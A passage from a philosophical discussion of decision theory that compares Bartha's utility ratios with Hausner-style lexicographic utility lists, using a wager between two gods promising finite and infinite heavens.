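Bartha argues that ratios are more flexible than a list of utilities in order of priority. Suppose one god, Argle, offers an endless life with finite happiness at every moment, and another, Bargle, offers one with infinite happiness at every moment. If Bargle's heaven has its own entry at the top of the list, a believer must choose Bargle however unlikely Bargle is to exist. Bartha finds it more reasonable to refuse to risk Argle's heaven for Bargle's when the alternative is an ordinary mortal life. Relative to that life, the utilities of the two heavens then have a ratio of 1, and the believer should choose whichever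 god is more likely to exist.

But Hausner's theorem implies that a list of utilities can represent this attitude too. The first utility is 1 for both heavens and 0 for a mortal life, and the second is higher for Bargle's heaven than for Argle's. The preferences of Bartha's cautious believer have the same structure as the sock-chooser's, with mortal life in place of death and the two heavens in place of the two colours of socks.
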